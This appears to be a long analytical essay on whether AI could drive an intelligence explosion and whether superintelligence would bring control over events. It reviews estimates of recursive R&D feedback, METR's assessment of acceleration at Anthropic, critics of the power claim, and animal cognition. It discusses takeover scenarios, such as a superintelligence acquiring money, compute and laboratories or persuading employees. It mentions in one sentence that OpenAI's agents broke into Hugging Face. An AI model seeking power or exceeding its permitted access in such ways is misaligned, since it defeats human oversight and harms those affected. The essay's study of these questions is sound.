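The corresponding data for AI are much worse. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review the available evidence and use a value of about 1 for r, which is the threshold. They assume that software efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate.

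Their sources give widely different estimates of the pace of software progress. The table shows what r would be for each estimate if research effort tripled every year. "Pretraining" is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
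| Pretraining, general estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All software progress, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All software progress, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.39 is also on the explosive side of the threshold. However, the figure for research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, and this spending may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing faster than assumed in the table, every value of r there is too high. The evidence is compatible with both a loop that fizzles out and one that accelerates.

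### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even if r is above 1, the loop could fail, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might keep research effort from growing as fast as A. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and that experiments took most of the rest. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other, a company that doubled its AI workforce would mainly make those workers wait longer for the same chips.

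To include this in the condition, let effort grow as A^s, where s is 1 if doubling A doubles effective effort and lower if the need for experiments slows research. Growth then accelerates only if r × s exceeds 1. If r is 1.2, s must exceed about 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. If larger models need larger experiments, computing power would limit progress more as AI systems improved.

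Software progress may depend on computing power in another way. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that new algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the computing power available for training caps the gains from better algorithms. AI researchers could then keep discovering algorithms indefinitely, but their employer would have to buy more chips to benefit from them.

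More capable AI systems also bring in revenue, which can pay for chips. This feedback loop is slower and depends on events outside the laboratory. For example, in the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### Two estimates from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. In past models, each doubling of computing power added about 4.5 points. If better software works like extra computing power, as they assume, and r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point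 more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate the loop would have sustained itself if switching to the newer model had made the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude models improved by 16 points after February 2025, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers thought AI made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the loop would be a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, but also that the gain per point has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

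The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam sees a much larger gap. In a guest post for the economist Noah Smith's blog, also in September, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The choice of productivity figure can account for most of this difference. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If Cunningham and colleagues had applied their method to those figures instead of the engineers' fourfold gain, they would have estimated that the loop was 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

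Naam relies on OpenAI's records of how its models performed on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could do with 80 per cent reliability took people about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, a leading model reached the same reliability on tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder to automate than such tests suggest, although he acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable. His evidence counts against full automation soon, but it is less informative about the strength of the loop today, because AI systems can add to research effort by helping people long before they can work alone.

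Smith's summary on Noahpinion lists another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found in April strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But a new kind of model can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research, so evidence for the loop has to show both that progress has accelerated and that AI caused the acceleration.

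### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, addresses both points. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on Anthropic's computing power, staff, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

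The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the test results give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was behind on the index and might simply have caught up.

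Todd had also suggested that an unusually large increase in training computing power might explain the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI systems as assistants, but METR saw some signs that the systems would soon do more by themselves.

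In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains do not directly speed up a company's progress. If the employees were right, the gap between their twelvefold gain and Anthropic's twofold gain would suggest that something other than the speed of individual work, perhaps experiments, limits the research.

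METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This bears directly on Thorstad's argument, but Infobae also reports that METR has no confidence in the conclusion because it has changed its view of the possible obstacles several times. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because, METR states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

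There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

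### Why a doubled rate does not settle the question

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from METR's findings and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Whether the acceleration will compound is in dispute, because it does so only if r × s exceeds 1.

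A doubled rate of progress is evidence of feedback. In Jones's model, progress stays steady when research effort grows steadily and ideas get harder to find at a constant rate. For progress to double, effective effort has to jump. If faster growth in computing power did not cause the jump, AI assistance is a likely cause. But such a jump can happen whether r is above or below 1.

Measuring only the initial speedup from AI tools may not show whether growth will later slow or accelerate. Suppose these tools quadruple effective research effort at two companies where λ is 0.5, so the growth rate of A doubles at both. AI systems then take over all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and effort rises in proportion to A. At the first company, β is 0.7 and r is about 0.7, so by the time A has grown another tenfold, its growth rate has fallen to 1.3 times the original. The second company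 has a β of 0.3 and an r of about 1.7, and the same tenfold increase in A raises the growth rate to 3.2 times the original.

The r condition concerns what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the speed-up, but this does not show what would happen if those resources did not grow at all. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Neither METR's finding nor the lack of a visible acceleration in earlier years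 is therefore enough to confirm or rule out an explosion.

The speed-up could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of development where it can easily check its results, until little is left to improve. For example, if the code that runs a model uses only half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Progress then depends on the parts that AI does not speed up. METR's estimate is vulnerable to this problem because it mostly reflects tasks whose answers are easy to check. An AI system might become excellent at such tasks without getting much better at choosing research directions or finding new methods.

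### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. According to Noahpinion's summary, they argue that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

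Their cost data support Thorstad's claim about diminishing returns, but rising costs alone do not show that r is below 1. On an index like Epoch's, each point represents roughly the same percentage gain in efficiency. If a company gains 15 points every year while its research budget triples annually, the cost per point also triples, whatever the value of r. Similarly, if ideas are getting harder to find, then β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ and that computing power not hold research back too much.

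Smith contrasts them with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, AI systems can check many of their answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, they went from unreliable addition to major open problems in about three years. Patel estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He expects software progress to speed up radically once AI systems match the best human researchers. His estimate covers the amount of effort but not λ, β or the supply of experiments.

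AI companies could measure some of these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, although using AI labour instead of human labour could reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

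## The objection that intelligence is overrated

Critics of the power claim can accept that a superintelligence will one day exist and still doubt that it would control events. Their argument runs like this:

1. Outcomes depend on resources, experiments, cooperation, time and luck as well as on intelligence.
2. Intelligence can make up for a lack of these only in part.
3. So even a very intelligent system need not control events.

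Almost everyone accepts the first step, but critics dispute how much the words "in part" concede. Humans also depend on food, tools, luck and one another's help, yet they decide what happens to gorillas. A superintelligence could likewise depend on many other things and still get its way. To rule this out, critics have to identify something it would need and could not obtain in time.

Some definitions of intelligence, including Yudkowsky's, rule out the objection. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a similar definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The critics use the word more narrowly, to mean the ability to reason and learn, and ask how much an agent can achieve with it.

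### Minds and their situations

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

Chollet argues that intelligence cannot work apart from a body, an upbringing and a set of problems. Human intelligence is specialized for human life, as an octopus's is for its own, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak when they return to society, and a clever person raised in the jungle would live like any other ape. Chollet concludes that a better brain achieves little by itself, just as speeding up a factory's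 conveyor belt does not raise the factory's output.

He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that this result is trivial and has no useful implications for the limits of AI. Most possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

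Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent does well if the coin has about that bias. Another program uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability from the tosses so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. Within a few hundred tosses it predicts a 73 per cent coin nearly as well as the first program does, and it adapts to every other bias too. A person would also notice if heads and tails alternated, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Generality therefore comes in degrees. Humans have enough of it to have walked on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for that.

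On upbringing, which the coin example does not address, Yudkowsky argues that species evolve to rely on whatever their environment always supplies. Human children have always grown up among people, so their need for company does not show how much of their intelligence comes from that company. He also points to Go, which human players learn from a long record of past games and from stronger opponents. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

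Go is unusually well suited to learning through self-play. Its rules are complete, so practice games work exactly like real ones, and a computer can play millions of them. A machine that practised medicine or diplomacy in simulation would have no guarantee that what it learned applied to real patients and governments. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a machine can learn without human teachers, but weaker evidence that it can learn without experience of the real world.

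### Thinking and experiment

The technology writer Kevin Kelly focuses on this dependence on the world in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

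Kelly argues that computer simulations are of limited help because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check against reality whether the omission matters. He accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, and his claim about experiments is only that discoveries would not come instantly. His essay also argues separately that minds do not form a ladder from less to more intelligent.

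Supporters reply that a fast mind could do an enormous amount between experiments. In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger imagines AI scientists whose only advantage is thinking a million times faster than people. They would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. Bensinger concedes in a note that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than the speed of thought.

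Yudkowsky roughly estimates that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could experiment only on computers, progress would speed up by perhaps 50 times. A speedup of that size would result if about 2 per cent of research time today were spent on waiting that faster thought could not shorten. If the share were 20 per cent, the same researchers would progress only five times as fast. The share could easily be higher still in work on living organisms. Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the size of this share, which varies from field to field and which neither has measured.

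Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this effect. In his model, a researcher tests one hypothesis after another, and a fraction r of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. Intelligence is the probability β that the researcher picks the best hypothesis instead of choosing at random. The chance that any given test leads to progress is then

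β + (1 − β) × r

The table compares an ordinary researcher, with a β of 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with a β of 0.9.

| Share of useful hypotheses (r) | Ordinary researcher's success rate | Superintelligent researcher's success rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| Close to 0% | 10% | 90% | 9 times |

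Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speed-up never exceeds the ratio between the two values of β. Luuk also simulated a physical field in which each test took 100 times as long as in a digital one. Even a researcher who always made the best choice took about 95 times as long to finish in the physical field.

The ceiling of nine follows from the chosen values and is not a prediction about real machines. If ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 900. In the model, intelligence also never makes a test quicker, whereas a good experimenter often finds a faster way to get the same answer. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration of his argument rather than a model of actual AI systems. They do show that progress can be slow despite a very large advantage in judgement, because someone still has to carry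 out the tests that matter.

Luuk recognises two exceptions. Experiments on software run at computer speed, so a system that sought power through computer networks would wait much less for results. Some routes to power may also need no new discoveries. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, but a machine would not need new physics to break into a bank. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest against the expectation that a superintelligence would quickly invent revolutionary physical technology, and weakest against the concern that it would misuse existing knowledge.

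### Intelligence, knowledge and control

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power, but Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans existed had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse, which has a far smaller brain but is not under the elephant's control.

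Davis also thinks Bostrom treats superintelligence as virtually omnipotent, able to outwit eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. Davis does not think greater speed justifies this, because it only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can by taking ten times as long.

Bensinger replies that Bostrom never claims omnipotence and that his argument does not need it. Human power over chimpanzees is decisive despite its many limits. Saving time is also the very advantage that worries Bostrom, since the slower side in a contest may never get to finish. However, Davis's reading did have some basis in Bostrom's writing. The abstract of *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006) warned that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" through its intellect and the technologies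 it could develop.

Bensinger responds to the elephant example by arguing that machines could gain speed, memory and the ability to copy themselves by routes that evolution could hardly have taken. The gap between machines and people therefore need not resemble any gap between animals. This is a fair answer to Davis, but it also weakens the supporters' comparison between humans and gorillas, because that comparison relies on differences between evolved brains too.

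Other critics separate intelligence from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can change the planet's climate, while their ancestors before modern technology could not, even though the two groups differ little biologically. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gain to knowledge and tools, and expect AI to become another tool that increases what people can do. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

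Luuk divides power into intelligence, knowledge and control, where control means the actions an agent is able and permitted to take. His example of intelligence without enough knowledge is Archimedes, who may have reasoned as well as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the necessary mathematics and measurements. Control without much intelligence is common. For example, a person of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship can cause enormous harm without understanding economics or engineering.

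These cases show that intelligence is neither sufficient for power nor always necessary for it. They are less informative about AI systems, which start with access to much of what people have written down and so lack only the knowledge that nobody has recorded. The example of a dictator who has power without exceptional intelligence does not show that an exceptional intelligence would remain powerless.

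### One mind against a society

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the world. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge and objects that other people produced, and to systems such as banks that let strangers cooperate. Grace infers that a machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else would be no better off than Alice.

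The same reasoning implies limits on what a somewhat superhuman system could do. A person twice as intelligent as anyone else would have a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and it did not finish quickly once John von Neumann joined. Grace therefore expects such a system to speed up a particular research project substantially, but not to outdo humanity across many fields.

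Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game that the champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Thousands of brains connected by slow human speech did not add up to one better player. But a chess move is a single decision that a crowd cannot easily divide, while building an atomic bomb requires mines, factories and many kinds of specialist. One superior mind is therefore much more likely to replace a crowd at work like chess than at work like building a bomb.

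The supporters' argument also does not depend on a single mind. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers if AI systems had the necessary skills. Grace makes an exception for systems that together match a whole society, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first slightly superhuman system would suddenly take over, but it is much weaker when applied to a large population of superintelligences.

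Grace also argues that ownership could limit the power of AI systems. Most people gain influence by selling their work and buying a share of what society produces. AI systems may do valuable work without wages, because their owners collect the income. Without money, legal rights or official positions, the systems would have few ordinary ways to accumulate power. A system could still take what it had not been given, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An owner could also use the systems to seize power, and their intelligence would then still be decisive, although a human would gain the power.

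People will also have AI tools. An AI artist from 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human of 2022 with an image generator. On this argument, humans with good tools might perform nearly as well as independent AI systems on large tasks that allow time for thought. Grace expects independent systems to keep a substantial advantage where events move quickly, because a person has to stop and operate a tool.

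### The comparison with chimpanzees

Supporters often suggest that a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the human advantage over chimpanzees came from changes that cannot happen twice. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that could express physics and biology, and from having no technology that improves over generations to having a great deal of it. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences and attributes them as much to cultural as to biological evolution.

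Later progress can only extend existing knowledge. Astronomers already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve their predictions only slightly. For the same reason, Vinding thinks people could understand a superintelligence much better than chimpanzees understand people. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, and economics and game theory describe how competing agents behave, however intelligent they are.

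An example in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet counts against this. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. People in 1517 already had symbolic language and a long technological tradition, so a very large gap in power can open between two societies that have both taken Vinding's steps. But this gap took centuries and many millions of people to open, which supports Vinding if the question is how quickly a machine could repeat it.

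Humans could also understand a machine in general terms without being able to control it. A physicist can calculate the maximum computing power of an enormous machine and still have no way to stop it. Vinding gives good reasons to think that humans would be less ignorant than chimpanzees are, but the power claim does not require humans to be completely ignorant.

### Acquiring the other resources

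The most general reply to these critics is Bostrom's point that a superintelligence could use its skills to acquire whatever it lacked at first. It could also reduce the role of luck by trying many plans at once. Everitt and colleagues add that it would usually have a motive to acquire more resources, because they help with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is a system that could work out which molecule would produce any desired protein shape. Such a system might build its own biological machinery, and would then no longer depend on most of the human economy. More generally, he argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy did not stop growing when some resource ran short in the Middle Ages.

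The economy is a mixed example for supporters. Growth got past one bottleneck after another, but it took centuries, and the solutions came from many people who were willing to trade. A machine that tried to gain control against people's wishes would face opponents who could refuse to sell to it, cut off its electricity or use similar machines against it. Yudkowsky's protein designer would need a laboratory before it could make its first molecule, so someone would have to supply one or be tricked into doing so.

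Each acquisition also makes the next one easier. A system with a little money can buy computing power, do more work and earn more. Whether this leads to control depends on how fast the cycle runs compared with how fast others respond. Governments and competitors would have time to notice if money, access and trust took years to accumulate, but they might not if a system could gain them within days through computer networks. Luuk makes this speed a separate condition for a rapid takeover. Persuading one employee is also of little use if important decisions need several people's approval through different channels.

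Critics are right that superintelligence does not by definition imply control. But they have not found a resource that intelligence could never obtain, and most of the obstacles they name would delay a superintelligence rather than stop it. Their objection is strong against a takeover within days that depends on new physical technology, but much weaker against a gradual gain in power by systems that people find useful and choose to supply with money, equipment and authority.

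### Evidence from people

Chollet argues that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible and would take over the world. They do not. Aaronson cites Newton, Einstein and von Neumann in reply, but famous cases are poor evidence for either side. All three transformed science, though none came close to ruling a country, and nobody knows how many equally able people achieved little.

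Systematic studies give a less one-sided picture than either list of examples. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg and two co-authors compared Swedish men's scores on a cognitive test for military conscripts with their later earnings. Average scores rose with earnings across most of the range but levelled off at high earnings, and the very highest earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have followed Americans who did exceptionally well at about age 13 on a mathematics test intended for much older students. As adults, these people were far more likely than the general population to earn doctorates and patents. Even within this group, those with the highest early scores tended to achieve more in science.

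The findings are compatible, partly because Keuschnigg and his co-authors looked at how able people with a given income were, while Lubinski and Benbow chose people for their ability and looked at what became of them. If ability always helps, but the largest incomes also require rare luck or a wealthy family, then the highest earners would be mostly lucky people of good but not extraordinary ability, and exceptionally able people would still do better on average than others. The kind of outcome matters too, since mathematical ability probably contributes more directly to a patent than to a high salary.

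Neither study isolates the effect of intelligence. Gifted children may have had more educated parents and better schools, and a high score may itself have brought them opportunities. Neither outcome is a good measure of control over events, and a patent gives its holder far less control than the decisive advantage that Bostrom describes.

The narrow range of human ability further limits what both studies can show. Suppose ability and some outcome correlate at 0.5 in a varied population. In a subgroup whose abilities vary only a fifth as much, the correlation falls to about 0.11, even though each extra point of ability helps just as much. If humans are such a subgroup among possible minds, people's intelligence could be weakly related to their power even if the relationship is strong over a wider range. But strong results among humans do not show that the benefits of intelligence continue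 beyond the human range.

Yudkowsky argues from genetics that the range of human intelligence is narrow. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination effectively. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mainly in how well the same equipment works. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger than other people's, nor did it run ten thousand times faster.

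Vinding uses chess ratings to dispute the claim that the range of human intelligence is narrow. A beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, and the best human rating ever is 2882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600, so the distance from beginner to champion is more than three times the distance from champion to perfection. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating Kasparov. However, much of the human range in chess comes from training, since a beginner can gain hundreds of points by practising. The figures are therefore better evidence of the range of human skill than of the range of human intelligence.

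Chess ratings also show that a small advantage in skill may be enough to win a direct contest. With a gap of about 700 rating points, the best human player would score only around 1.5 per cent against a perfect machine. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, while the critics' argument depends on unequal resources.

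## Whether intelligence is one quantity: evidence from animal cognition

Arguments for an intelligence explosion often assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale, from mice through people to superintelligent machines. Chess players can be ranked this way because every game of chess has the same goal. If there is no such scale for minds in general, it is unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion. Animals can test this assumption because they solve very different problems with very different brains.

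### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium compares the ranking of minds to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species descends from an unbroken line of ancestors going back about three billion years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks a ladder of intelligence is just as mythical. He names eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and argues that nobody has evidence for ranking their intelligence. In his view, a mind combines many kinds of thinking, and each species is good at some of them. He writes, without citing a study, that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, though his general point does not depend on this claim.

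Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could outperform specialists at everything. He expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind that surpass people in some ways and not in others. But he concedes that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more precisely that general intelligence depends on how many kinds of goal an agent can achieve by using information, and in how many kinds of environment. There are countless possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count. Any single score therefore depends on the choice of weights. The invented scores below illustrate the problem.

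| | Mathematics | Manual skill | Overall, if mathematics counts for 70% | Overall, if mathematics counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Machine A | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Machine A is more intelligent than the person under one choice of weights and less intelligent under the other. Machine B is more intelligent than the person under both.

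Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if minds have no linear order, intelligence cannot be the thing that grows exponentially. Even a linear order would not be enough, because a claim that intelligence doubles also needs a unit. If we know only the order in which runners finished a race, for example, we cannot tell whether the winner ran twice as fast as anyone else. A different selection of tests could change both the scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the apparent speed of progress.

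Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. For example, an image-recognition program can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so such mistakes do not prove critics' claim that these programs understand nothing. Similarly, a high IQ score does not show that a machine has the broad abilities that might accompany such a score in a person.

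Deery, in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that a species' intelligence should be measured against its own survival needs, so it makes little sense to ask whether a bat is more intelligent than a gorilla. Deery concludes that nobody can currently build a machine that is intelligent in the way animals are, because evolution has not shaped machines and engineers have no substitute for it. Even if he is right, a machine could be better than people at designing machines.

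### Chimpanzees, ravens and bees

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reports the best-known case of an animal apparently beating people at a mental task. Six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the ascending order of the numerals they hid. The shortest time is too brief to look around the screen, and a random guess has only a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

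Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with two chimpanzees, a young male, Ayumu, and his mother, Ai. The students did worse when the numerals were shown for less time, but Ayumu did not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, report that when the numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, Ayumu was about 79 per cent accurate and the students about 38 per cent. Ai scored below the students' average.

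The comparison was unfair to the students because each chimpanzee completed 500 trials in this test and each student only 50, and Ayumu had already practised extensively on a version without time pressure. Two people matched him after Silberberg and Kearns gave them practice, and Cook and Wilson (2010) found that two students substantially outperformed him after enough practice. *The Chimp Challenge*, by Roberts and Quillinan, mentions a report of a chimpanzee result that people may not have matched, 80 per cent accuracy with eight numerals. But Ayumu's score with five is not evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that humans had lost this kind of memory in exchange for abilities such as language, but if practised people do as well as Ayumu, humans may not have lost it.

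Researchers disagree even about how much a chimpanzee can hold in mind. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews many experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold one to three items, compared with five to nine for adult humans. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to avoid boxes they had already chosen. The best remembered at least four choices, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Results for a single ability in a single species can therefore depend heavily on the task.

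Birds that store food are a better example of a specialised ability. They rely on memory to find the food, and the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, takes up more of their forebrain than it does in birds that store little or nothing. Ravens store food, so they might be expected to do well on tests of spatial memory. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, using 15 tasks adapted from a set for apes and children. The birds had to follow food hidden under moving cups, choose the larger of two piles, work out from a rattle which cup held a peanut, and respond to a person's pointing or gaze. Eight hand-raised ravens began the tests at 4 months old, and seven completed further rounds at 8, 12 and 16 months.

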